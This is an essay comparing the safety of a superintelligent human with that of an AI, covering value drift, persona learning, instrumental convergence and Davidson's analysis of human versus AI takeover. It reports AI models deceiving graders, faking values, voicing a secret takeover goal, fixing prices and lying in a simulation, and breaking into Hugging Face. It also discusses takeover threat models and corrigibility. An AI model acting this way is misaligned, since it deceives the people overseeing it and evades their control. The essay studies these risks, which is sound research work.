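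*Why would making humans smarter help?* admits that a "human alignment problem" would remain in a weak sense. Any group trying to create superintelligence would face the usual problems of organisations, such as members whose interests differ from those of the people they work for, and these problems would matter far more than usual. Yudkowsky and Soares call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. They expect such problems to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence increases slowly and they work in a well-designed institution. The argument therefore relies heavily on these conditions, since being human is not enough on its own.

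### One kind of brain, many moralities

Psychopathy is the obvious counterexample to the claim that having a human brain makes someone kind. People with strong psychopathic traits feel little empathy or guilt, and psychologists often put them at about 1% of adults, though the figure depends heavily on the test. The evolutionary argument allows for such people because it implies that nearly everyone has the complicated machinery behind emotions, but not that it is equally strong in everyone, just as all robins have feathers but some have smoother ones. A person may recognise fear in someone's face and not be moved by it.

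If 1% of people are psychopaths, a team of 20 chosen at random has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of including at least one. Screening would reduce this risk, but an intelligent psychopath who wanted to join would have good reason to appear altruistic. The rate could also be higher among volunteers for a programme that offers great power, since they are not a random sample of humanity.

The range of normal human morality is a bigger problem because it involves nearly everybody. Ordinary Romans enjoyed watching men fight to the death, and slave owners who loved their own children sold other people's. There is no reason to think their brains were built differently from those of the people who later abolished slavery. Both groups could feel sympathy, but they had learned to direct it at different people.

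Some moral disagreements may come from different beliefs about the facts rather than different values. The Dexters and Sinisters in Yudkowsky's traffic example both want fewer deaths, so better information would end their disagreement. If most human disputes were like theirs, superintelligence would settle them by correcting people's beliefs. But Yudkowsky invented a planet for his example because he couldn't think of an interesting real issue that people argue about purely in those terms. Many slave owners could see that their slaves were suffering and kept them enslaved anyway.

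Humans have similar brains, so they have similar emotions and share concerns such as family, friendship, fairness and reputation. This is an advantage over a mind that might have none of these. But it does not determine how people treat those they regard as outsiders, and a superintelligent human might regard everyone else as an outsider.

### What enhancement might change

Even if a superintelligent human starts with good values, she might not keep them. Some changes would be acceptable, since people also hope that education will change them for the better. Value drift is a problem when her earlier self would have rejected the result had she foreseen it.

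A superintelligent human can't avoid the risk completely, because no natural brain is superintelligent and someone would have to change the brain or add something to it. Changing it might affect whatever made the person kind. Adding to it might leave those parts alone, but if the addition did most of the thinking, the person would be in much the same position as someone who relies on an AI and needs it to be aligned.

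Changes in brain chemistry are one possible cause of value drift. The brain uses the same chemicals for many purposes, so a drug that improves one function may disturb others. For example, some patients with Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively after taking dopamine-mimicking drugs for their movement problems. A drug that improved memory or concentration might similarly change how much someone enjoyed winning or cared about company. The person might not see this as a side effect, because it would just feel like wanting different things.

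Isolation could also change her. People keep their values partly by arguing with friends who notice when they are making excuses. If none of her friends could follow her reasoning, they would struggle to tell an excuse from an insight. She might also lose interest in them. Humans often treat less intelligent creatures badly. Most people are fond of animals, but most also buy meat from farms where pigs and chickens live in miserable conditions. If a superintelligent human came to see us as we see pigs, she could keep all of her human emotions and still treat us badly.

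New options might make her act differently even if her brain and friendships stayed the same. An accountant may be honest for thirty years in a firm where stealing is impossible. Nobody, perhaps including him, knows what he would do with an unmonitored account. If he stole from it, his values would not strictly have drifted, but anyone who had trusted his record would be as badly off as if they had.

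The last cause is self-modification. The Gandhi example, which Yudkowsky later restated with a pill that would make Gandhi enjoy murder, gives a good reason to expect minds to avoid changes they can see are bad. It is less helpful for a pill that improves memory but has an unknown effect on sympathy. Anyone who took that pill would then judge whether it was an improvement using values it may have changed.

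Yudkowsky thought an AI might cope with this better than a person. Engineers use formal proofs to check chips with 155 million transistors, and a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten. An AI that could check changes to its own code in this way might keep the same goals through many revisions. Nobody can do this for a brain. Today's AI systems don't have this advantage either, because training sets the billions of numbers that determine their behaviour, and nobody can prove much about what that behaviour will be. Keeping an AI's goals the same would also help only if they were the right goals.

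Small risks also add up. As an invented example, suppose each step of enhancement has a 98% chance of leaving a person's character intact. After two steps the chance is still about 96%, but after fifty it is only 36%. This assumes the steps are independent and that nobody notices and reverses a bad one. Going slowly would improve the odds by giving unenhanced colleagues time to check.

So it matters a great deal how far the enhancement goes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend going only one or two steps beyond researchers like Einstein or John von Neumann, which they think might be enough for work on alignment. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described the range from the village idiot to Einstein as a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. On that scale, someone a step or two past Einstein would still be very close to the normal human range.

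Even this would involve more than adding brainpower. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would catch themselves rationalising and stop being systematically overconfident, which would make them different in character from most scientists. But these changes are small compared with becoming superintelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?* makes clear that the researchers would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. This is a sensible limit, but it means that the "pre-aligned" argument covers only unusually clever scientists, not the superintelligent human in the symmetry claim.

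### Characters learned from human writing

When Yudkowsky described mind design space, nobody knew how people would build advanced AI. Companies now build AI assistants from language models, which first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that these assistants are surprisingly human-like. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

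Their account covers two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict how a text continues. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It therefore learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or "personas", from real people to fictional robots. In post-training, developers reinforce helpful and accurate answers. On this account, that mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly deal with.

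Some of the evidence comes from how training in one area affects behaviour in others. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, the models also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. This makes more sense if the model treats each example as evidence about the character who is speaking than if it only learns a habit of writing bad code, because a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. When researchers kept the same code but changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, the wider malice did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising him for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act rather than to bully.

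Other evidence comes from inside the models. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and others found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that increased or reduced this kind of misbehaviour when they turned it up or down. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and others found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, with the Assistant lying near helpful human professionals. A similar direction existed before post-training. Both results suggest that developers are adjusting characters the model learned from human writing, rather than creating motives from nothing.

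This considerably weakens the argument from mind design space, because an AI that learns to be a character from human writing is not a random sample from that space. But the characters it can learn include the machines in our stories. When someone began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model generated text giving the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training rewarded this goal, and think the model learned it from well-known stories about AI takeover.

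They want to give models better examples to learn from. They cite Tice and others (2026), who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the training text made the finished assistant more benign, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it less so. Some traits they want, such as being comfortable with being switched off, are rare in stories of any kind, so developers may have to write those examples themselves.

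An AI with a human-like character could still be dangerous. If Marks and colleagues are right, any danger would probably come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which investigators would at least know to look for. But the AI would then have human faults as well as human virtues, which is roughly what the symmetry claim predicts about motive.

The account also has trouble with behaviour that is not human-like. Models have produced the answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and some strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues explain this as a model failing to portray its character accurately, like an author whose factual mistake makes the character wrong too. That may be correct, but almost any strange behaviour could be explained this way, which makes the account hard to refute. They also warn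 that current methods may be better at finding patterns left over from pre-training than new ones, which would make the evidence for the account look stronger than it is.

### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can't infer human-like motives from a model's human-like output. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She might become very good at acting drunk, but she would not get drunk. If she did, she would start confusing one drunk with another, and her predictions would get worse. Similarly, a model that predicts what people write about their experiences on psychedelic drugs should not end up thinking like someone on drugs.

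Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humans often predict anger by letting themselves feel a little angry, which works because the other person has the same kind of brain. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain, so they see no reason to think it would predict anger best by becoming angry. Similarly, they say that a model trained to predict only humanity's kindest words might move its users to tears, but would still be giving a performance.

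The example of drunkenness suits their argument because being drunk makes people worse at predicting. Kindness doesn't, so the point about confusion gives no reason to think a good predictor can't be kind. But they also argue that a model has to predict honest people and swindlers equally well, and it can't share the motives of both. Learning to predict people therefore doesn't, by itself, give a model the values of any of them.

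Marks and colleagues mostly agree with this. They also distinguish the model from the character it portrays, and think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the model itself. The disagreement is about what happens once post-training has selected one character, the Assistant. All the system's goals might come from that character, with the model merely running it as an operating system runs a program. Or the model might have its own goals and play the Assistant only while that serves them. People call this second possibility the masked shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Marks and colleagues do not claim to know how complete their account is.

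When Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's kindness would not be "real", they could mean that the model feels nothing or that something other than kindness controls what it does. Only the second matters for safety. An actress who never broke character would be as safe as the person she was playing, whatever she felt. The experiments with GPT-4o are some evidence that a model's character affects what it does, because changing a pattern tied to human characters changed how the model behaved. But they can't show whether a far more capable system would stay in character if breaking character gave it a good chance of gaining power.

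Training is also becoming less like imitation. Newer models practise on tasks such as computer-generated maths problems, where success depends on getting the right answer rather than on imitating people. The more a system is trained this way, the less we can infer about its goals from its origins in human writing.

Behaviour alone may not show whether a mind has human values. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A ruthless human manager might do the same, and so might a mind with no human motives. We can be more confident about why a person behaves kindly, because we have the same sort of brain and know how kindness usually comes about. A skilled psychopath can exploit this confidence, but most people are not psychopaths, and nobody yet knows what is normal for an AI.

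## The argument that an AI could be safer than a human

People evolved sympathy and friendship, but also jealousy, vengefulness and a taste for dominating one another. An AI has no such evolutionary history. Its makers choose what to reward it for and can watch it more closely than anyone can watch a person. Some writers conclude that an AI could have better motives than a human with the same power. One of them, Tom Davidson, leans towards thinking that even an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

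### Minds that never had rivals

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun (2019), then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They describe intelligence as a means of reaching goals, which doesn't by itself create a wish to rule. People link the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others and reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct.

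Zador and LeCun use elephants as one of their examples. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally clever, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. This is decent evidence that a clever mind can lack ambition, but it can't show that any particular AI will.

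*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, describes how this reasoning leads optimists to conclude that evolved aliens from a distant galaxy might threaten us, but an intelligence we made ourselves would not. By that logic, a superintelligent human might also threaten us, because humans evolved too.

The geneticist Preston Estep made a related argument in the journal *AI and Society* in 2025, and blamed fears of an AI takeover partly on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that lack them. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn of the opposite mistake, which is expecting a machine to act mechanically because it is a machine. They think the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who once asked an interviewer whether he could imagine a machine writing a novel or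 poetry, expected a chess computer's play to feel mechanical. Similarly, an AI might do what ambitious people do without feeling anything like ambition.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more detailed account of where drives come from. Living things die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, so natural selection gave them many internal checks that steer them away from harm. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Competition for food then produced pecking orders and, in humans, struggles for wealth and status. A language model has no body to maintain. Heylighen says that if the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to get the power back. He expects AI to be submissive because companies keep the systems that please their users. The danger he sees is flattery, since chatbots have already encouraged some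 people in their delusions.

But AI systems also face a kind of selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among companies and armies will produce AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes that this would give them the instincts of evolved creatures. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says that we use the word "goal" for two very different things. An animal's goals are drives that it can't bargain away and that it carries from one situation to the next.

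The traits an AI system ends up with depend largely on who selects it. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that obeyed, and customers who can tell good work from bad will similarly favour AI systems that do good work. Customers who can't tell the difference will sometimes favour the system that is best at making its work look good. Neither kind of selection needs to produce anything like an animal's instinct for dominance, but selection by customers who can't judge the work could produce an AI that is skilled at deceiving people.

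An AI's lack of evolved drives also removes less of the danger than it seems to. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that nearly all serious accounts of superintelligence reject the idea of a spontaneous robot uprising. In these accounts, the risk comes from indifference, and an AI without human emotions and needs is more dangerous than a hostile one. Zador and LeCun therefore refute a fear that careful writers had mostly given up. Their point matters more for the comparison with humans, because a superintelligent human could bear a grudge and might keep her enemies alive to hurt them, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

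### Power without ambition

The standard reply to Zador and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the idea that power can be useful to an AI that doesn't enjoy it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) covers a long-running argument over Steve Omohundro's 2008 proposal that AI systems would tend to develop "basic drives" such as self-preservation. Critics object that he gave no mechanism by which a machine could acquire these drives without the machinery that produced them in living things. Defenders answer that no special machinery is necessary if survival is useful. One critic says people should simply not build systems so stupid as to have a goal of self-preservation, but this doesn't help if the goal arises without anyone building it in.

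Heylighen objects that the agent in the convergence argument, which chooses every step by how well it serves one fixed goal, would have far too many options to compare. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, far more than any computer could check. An agent that tried to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, sunspots, rust and nesting birds, and for the ways its plans interfered with one another.

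Real minds avoid this problem because they have many values and habits that rule out most options before they consider them. Heylighen argues that a language model learns these values and habits, including ordinary morality, from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh as raw material. On this view, an agent clever enough to be dangerous would need values too varied for the paperclip story to apply, and the orthogonality thesis fails for language models because they learn knowledge and values together.

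The calculation shows that no agent can find the best possible plan, but seeking power only requires a good one. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. Having many values doesn't prevent ambition either. Heylighen's own examples of people who fought for power include Roman emperors and medieval kings, who on his account had the same messy mixture of values as everyone else.

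Recent AI behaviour also counts against Heylighen's argument. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face sought better internet access without any evolved drives. Heylighen could correctly reply that they were still pursuing a task that people had given them, but that didn't prevent the break-in. He also overstates how reliably human writing filters out bad ideas. He accepts that a model might learn the paperclip plan from discussions of the thought experiment, and Claude Opus 4 did once name making paperclips as its secret goal.

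*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. Proud or vengeful people sometimes attempt coups that are very unlikely to succeed, and their failures alert everyone else. An AI that valued power only as a means would make fewer rash attempts, but people would also get fewer warnings.

### Drives by design

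LeCun thinks engineers can build in drives that make AI safe, rather than just leave drives out. He claimed on Twitter that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate", according to Futurism's *Yann Thoughts*. He pointed out that political and business leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves and don't feel threatened. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to have objectives and built-in guardrails that make them safe by construction, and that he compares the task to making aircraft safe.

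LeCun doesn't have this confidence in today's language models. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, quotes him as calling them "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested making advanced AI more like a predictive model, without goals of its own. LeCun instead recommends a system that can only pursue the goals its makers give it, within the limits they set.

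Heylighen and LeCun agree that AI lacks evolved drives, but Heylighen thinks it absorbs our morality from human writing, while LeCun thinks imitating us makes it unsafe. According to Marks and colleagues, a model can learn both human virtues and human vices. If they are right, anyone who trusts AI because it did not evolve still has to explain why it would not learn some of the vices.

LeCun's own design shows how hard it is to choose good drives. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his proposal for a module of built-in motives. A robot might feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans, to encourage empathy, or when its energy supply is full. But the robot could satisfy the first drive by producing only the appearance of joy, like the AI Yudkowsky imagined that measured happiness by smiles and filled the universe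 with tiny smiling faces. The second drive resembles hunger, so it would give the machine a survival instinct, which Zador and LeCun had said it would not need.

### What training rewards

Davidson (2025) makes the fullest case that an AI could be safer than a human in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which his research organisation, Forethought, released in January and updated in May. He warns at the start that it is a rough research note, with less certain methods and conclusions than usual. He asks whether a person using AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI taking over for itself.

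He first compares the average human with the average AI, and says that people fall far short of their own moral standards while current AI systems are patient, honest and kind. He thinks the difference comes from how each was trained. Evolution favored ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. A person's upbringing corrects some of this, but other people can't read her thoughts or watch her all day, so she also learns that she can sometimes gain by being selfish. Developers can choose an AI's training examples, monitor what it does and even what it thinks, and reward it for kindness far more often than anyone could reward a child.

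But developers can only reward behaviour that looks good to them. Davidson accepts that as AI systems become superhuman, training may increasingly reward them for tricking people into thinking they have done a better job than they have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets a task it can't do. It earns 0.3 points for admitting failure, 1 point for a convincing fake that nobody notices, and 0 for a fake that graders catch. If graders catch a share c of the fakes, faking earns 1 − c points on average, which is more than honesty earns unless graders catch at least 70%. If the AI instead loses 1 point for each detected fake, faking earns 1 − 2c on average, and the threshold falls to 35%. Davidson hopes that developers can stay ahead by using AI systems they already trust to help check more capable ones.

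Grace had raised the concern that a sufficiently clever AI might fake good values until it was free to act, and a commenter on Davidson's note thought this was the main problem. Graders could then catch every faked answer and still learn nothing about the AI's goals. Children also behave well when adults are watching, but they can rarely keep up a false character for years. Close monitoring is therefore a good reason to trust an AI that cannot yet plan around it, but a much weaker reason to trust a superintelligence.

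Davidson raises another problem with his own argument. As internet text runs out, developers rely more on training tasks that a computer can score automatically. He suggests that this training might give an AI a drive to make progress minute by minute, or an aversion to a clock showing that the task is late. These traits are useful in an engineer, but he thinks an AI motivated mainly by them might use the future for something almost worthless to humans.

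The balance may differ between jobs. Davidson expects AI counsellors and teachers to get plenty of training in kindness, and AI systems in logistics or engineering to get much less. One remedy would be to train an AI programmer in a virtual company with colleagues and customers, and have developers occasionally rate how it treats them.

### Who would actually seize power

Davidson then compares the few humans and AIs that would seize power, rather than the average ones. He thinks we know roughly how much human values vary but are much less sure about AI values, which might be alien. He draws two bell curves showing how good the values of humans and AIs might be. The AI curve has a higher average but is also wider. A line marks how bad a mind's values must be before it seizes power. In his drawing, the AIs beyond that line have worse values than the humans beyond it.

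He then rejects the line, arguing that whether a mind seizes power depends mostly on how much it respects law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it would do with the world afterwards. A reformer might stage a coup because she thinks her plans are wonderful. For an AI, the relevant trait is corrigibility, which means letting people correct it or switch it off. A takeover would show that training for corrigibility had failed, but would be only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values.

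An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the goodness of a mind's values follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for humans, and mean 1 and standard deviation 3 for AIs. If every mind below −1 seized power and no others did, about 16% of humans and 25% of AIs would seize power.

The lowest 16% of a normal distribution average 1.525 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest 25% average about 1.265 below. The humans who seize power therefore average 0 − 1 × 1.525, or about −1.5. The AIs that seize power average 1 − 3 × 1.265, or about −2.8, which is worse, even though AIs are better on average.

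Now suppose that seizing power depends on a separate trait, such as respect for other people's authority, and that the 16% of humans and 25% of AIs with the least of it take over. If this trait's correlation with good values is r, the average for those who take over falls only r times as far. With r = 0.3, the humans average 0 − 0.3 × 1.525, or about −0.5, and the AIs average 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.265, or about −0.1, so the AIs now have better values on average.

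| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (values alone decide) | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| 0.44 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 (values play no part) | 0 | 1 |

Every row has the same minds and the same number of takeovers. Two people could agree about how good humans and AIs are, and how often each would seize power, but disagree about which takeover would be worse because they disagree about how strongly restraint correlates with good values. Nobody has measured this correlation in a superintelligence of either kind, and it may differ between them. It is high for humans if those who seize power are mostly cruel narcissists, and high for AIs if the same fault in training ruins both an AI's corrigibility and its values.

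The spread of values matters as well as the average. Even with r = 0.3, about 16% of the AIs that seize power have values below −3, compared with about 0.4% of the humans, so someone who mainly wants to avoid the very worst values might still prefer a human takeover. The result also depends on the AIs starting with a higher mean. If their mean were 0 instead of 1, with the same shares seizing power, the AIs that seize power would average about −1.1, worse than the humans who do.

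### The kind of person who takes over

Davidson expects a human who seized power to be far worse than average. He suspects such people would tend to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). They might also torture people out of sadism or revenge, motives he thinks an AI is less likely to have. However, he notes that ruthless people often behave badly to get ahead, so a ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone and might become kinder. This is plausible unless the ruler enjoys cruelty.

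Davidson also thinks an AI that managed to take over would have to be extremely smart, and would therefore avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats. He calls this "a very big deal". The advantage is smaller when the AI is compared with a superintelligent human, who would be just as smart, and Davidson admits that even an ordinary dictator could follow an AI's advice. Avoiding mistakes is also only good if the ruler's aims are tolerable.

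Finally, Davidson argues that an AI's values would probably not be very alien, because humans and AI systems form many of the same high-level concepts. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* replied that systems trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. One critic cited a system that learned to spot rulers when its makers wanted it to spot tumours. A ruler is a familiar concept, so this example supports Davidson's claim that people could understand an AI's goals, but not his hope that those goals would be good.

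### Replies on LessWrong

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. When Davidson asked whether the difficulty would affect how bad an AI takeover was as well as how likely, Hubinger said it would affect both. He guessed that Davidson's view would hold if companies mainly trained AI on text and a little human feedback, but he expected them to rely much more on rewarding results. Another commenter already assumed that any AI capable of a takeover would have nearly random goals, so he would learn little from a takeover. Both commenters question whether the AIs' average would be higher, as the example above assumes.

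Other critics thought, much as Cohen and Hutter do, that a human ruler was far less likely than an AI to cause human extinction. One reply was that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone at will. One commenter thought a dictator's wish to be loved or feared might not protect people either, because the dictator could find AI companions funnier, more attractive and just as satisfying.

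Even a terrible human regime might end some day, whereas extinction is permanent. Commenters mentioned that dictators age, sleep and have bodies that others can harm. But this argument applies much better to past dictators than to one with superhuman AI, who might become immortal and almost impossible to assassinate.

One commenter argued that few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies, so a human takeover might leave most of the universe in good condition, with the worst effects near the dictator. Someone replied that a selfish ruler would also want distant matter as fuel to keep himself alive for as long as physics allows. This too depends on whether his wants level off or keep growing.

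Another objection was that comparing averages is unfair to humans, who can gain from behaving badly in ways that an AI in a simulated game cannot. The commenter suggested that an AI with similar opportunities and incentives might behave much like a person. He added that chain restaurants often treat customers better than small ones do because they have more reputation to lose, and that AI companies may train their systems to behave well for the same reason. But that reason applies only while the company can punish or replace the AI.

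The comparison also depends on which humans would take power. If a company secures its AI systems badly, the most likely human rulers are people able and willing to steal those systems, and one commenter thought the typical outcome would then be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the people in control would probably be better than thieves, but the AIs that took over would still be those willing to scheme against humans.

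Human and AI takeovers may also be hard to tell apart, since a human ruler would depend on obedient AI to watch, decide and act for him. An AI with decent values of its own might refuse to help with a coup, but one with the hardwired drive to submit that LeCun proposes would not. Making AI more submissive could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but make a human takeover easier.

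## How people and AI systems behave in comparable tests

Researchers can test some of these claims about motive. If intelligence improved people's goals, more intelligent people would already behave better than others. If power corrupts, ordinary people should behave worse when an experimenter gives them power. And if Davidson is right that current AI systems are more honest than people, they should refuse dishonest work at least as often as people do. Psychologists and economists have studied the questions about people for decades, but few experiments have given people and AI systems the same task.

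### Clever people and cooperation

Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
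|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 each | 12 for you, 50 for the other |
| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for the other | 25 each |

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (50 instead of 48) or defects (25 instead of 12). But if both defect for this reason, each gets 25 instead of the 48 they would get if both cooperated.

A selfish player can do better by cooperating if the game repeats. Suppose her partner will cooperate until she defects, and never again after that. By defecting, she gains 2 now but loses 23 in every later round. If each round has a probability p of leading to another, she can expect p/(1 − p) more rounds, so cooperating is better for her when 23p/(1 − p) is greater than 2, or when p is above 8%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her partner will always defect, p must be above about 39%.

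The economist Garett Jones (2008) combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many universities and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a forum post about the result, points out that universities vary less than the whole population does, and that a sample of humans has no implications for minds without human motivations. University averages also don't show whether the cleverest students were the ones who cooperated. Segal and Hershberger (1999) came closer to testing this by having pairs of twins, who knew they were playing each other, play 100 rounds. Pairs with a higher average IQ cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

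In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise similar. The groups cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation then became almost complete in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. *Cooperative smarts* (2015), a blog post, quotes estimates of the strategies people used in a similar experiment. Low scorers on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely than not to defect in every round, while high scorers almost never did. High scorers mostly cooperated until their partner defected, then either defected from then on or copied their partner's last move.

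These results are encouraging, but they probably don't show that clever people are kinder. Proto and colleagues also formed groups by personality. Agreeableness, which as they measured it includes altruism and trust, is the trait closest to kindness, but it increased cooperation only for a while, as did conscientiousness. In the published version of the study, Proto and colleagues (2019) describe the effect of intelligence as large and long-lasting.

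They suspect that less intelligent players sometimes know the right rule but fail to follow it. In a 2008 experiment by Duncan and colleagues, people had to read out letters on the right of each pair of symbols and switch to the left when a minus sign appeared. Low scorers tended to ignore the sign, although people who make this mistake can often state the rule if asked. The equivalent mistake in the prisoner's dilemma is to take the extra 2 and forget the 23s.

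If clever players cooperate because they can see that it is profitable, they should stop when it isn't, and this is roughly what happened. Proto and colleagues found no difference between the groups when the game was less likely to continue. *Cooperative smarts* describes a version in which cooperation was less profitable in the long run, and the low scorers in that version were, if anything, slightly more cooperative. A superintelligent human with no reason to fear retaliation would be in much the same position as someone playing a single round, so these experiments give little reason to expect her to cooperate.

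Some evidence on the other side comes from a trust game played only once. One player can send money to a second, who can then send some back. A selfish second player would keep everything, so a selfish first player would send nothing. According to Proto and colleagues, Burks and others (2009) found that people with higher IQ scores sent more. As second players, they returned more to people who had been generous and less to people who had not. Second players could not earn anything by returning money, so this is better evidence of good motives than cooperation in a repeated game. But it is evidence of reciprocity, which might not protect people who had very little to offer a superintelligence.

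A superintelligent human would know that everyone else was less intelligent. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) tested what happens when players know about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In another game, where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. The differences in intelligence between these players were tiny compared with the gap between a superintelligence and a student.

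### Clever psychopaths

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, found that more intelligent people were very slightly less psychopathic (a correlation of −0.07). They analyzed 94 studies with 46,784 participants, who included children, students, patients and prisoners. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, an analysis of 143 studies, found almost the same correlation (−0.075). It found no significant relationship between intelligence and either narcissism or Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people).

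The correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy is weak, but it could matter at very high IQs. If psychopathy scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of people count as psychopaths, and the same relationship holds at an IQ of about 145, then roughly 0.55% of people at that IQ would be psychopaths. A random team of 20 such people would have about a 10% chance of including at least one, compared with about 18% for a team drawn from the general population. That risk is lower, but still too high for a team with unlimited power.

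Psychopathy also combines several traits, which relate to intelligence in different ways. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that more intelligent people tended to be less emotionally cold (a correlation of −0.16) but more charming and manipulative (0.14), though few studies had measured these traits separately. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* found no relationship between intelligence and charm or manipulativeness, and a negative one with impulsive and criminal behaviour. Both analyses suggest that selecting intelligent people would not keep out manipulators. Intelligence tests are most likely to exclude reckless psychopaths, who are also the easiest to catch.

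The true relationship could be stronger than either average suggests. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* also combined the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people, and found a correlation of −0.32. Most samples contain a limited range of people, such as only prisoners or only students, which can hide a relationship. But seven studies could also give an unusual result by chance, and the paper treats the larger analysis as more reliable.

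### Giving people a little power

Real leaders are poor evidence on whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding how much power each person has.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues used games for real money to test how power affects leaders in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders had complete freedom to decide what they and their followers earned. They could benefit the group, or they could raise their own earnings in a way that reduced the group's total. The experimenters varied the number of followers and how much discretion the leaders had. In a study with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more of either.

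In another study, with 240 participants, Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders over time. They found that honest people made fewer antisocial decisions at the start, but that their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. Choosing an honest person to make superintelligent would therefore help at first, but might help less the longer she was in charge.

Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and high baseline testosterone. This fits Zador and LeCun's suggestion that the urge to dominate comes from testosterone, which an AI lacks, rather than from intelligence. However, 240 people is a small sample for detecting an interaction between two causes, and results of this kind often fail to replicate. The effects of followers and discretion are more relevant to the comparison with AI, since an AI could have many followers and a lot of discretion.

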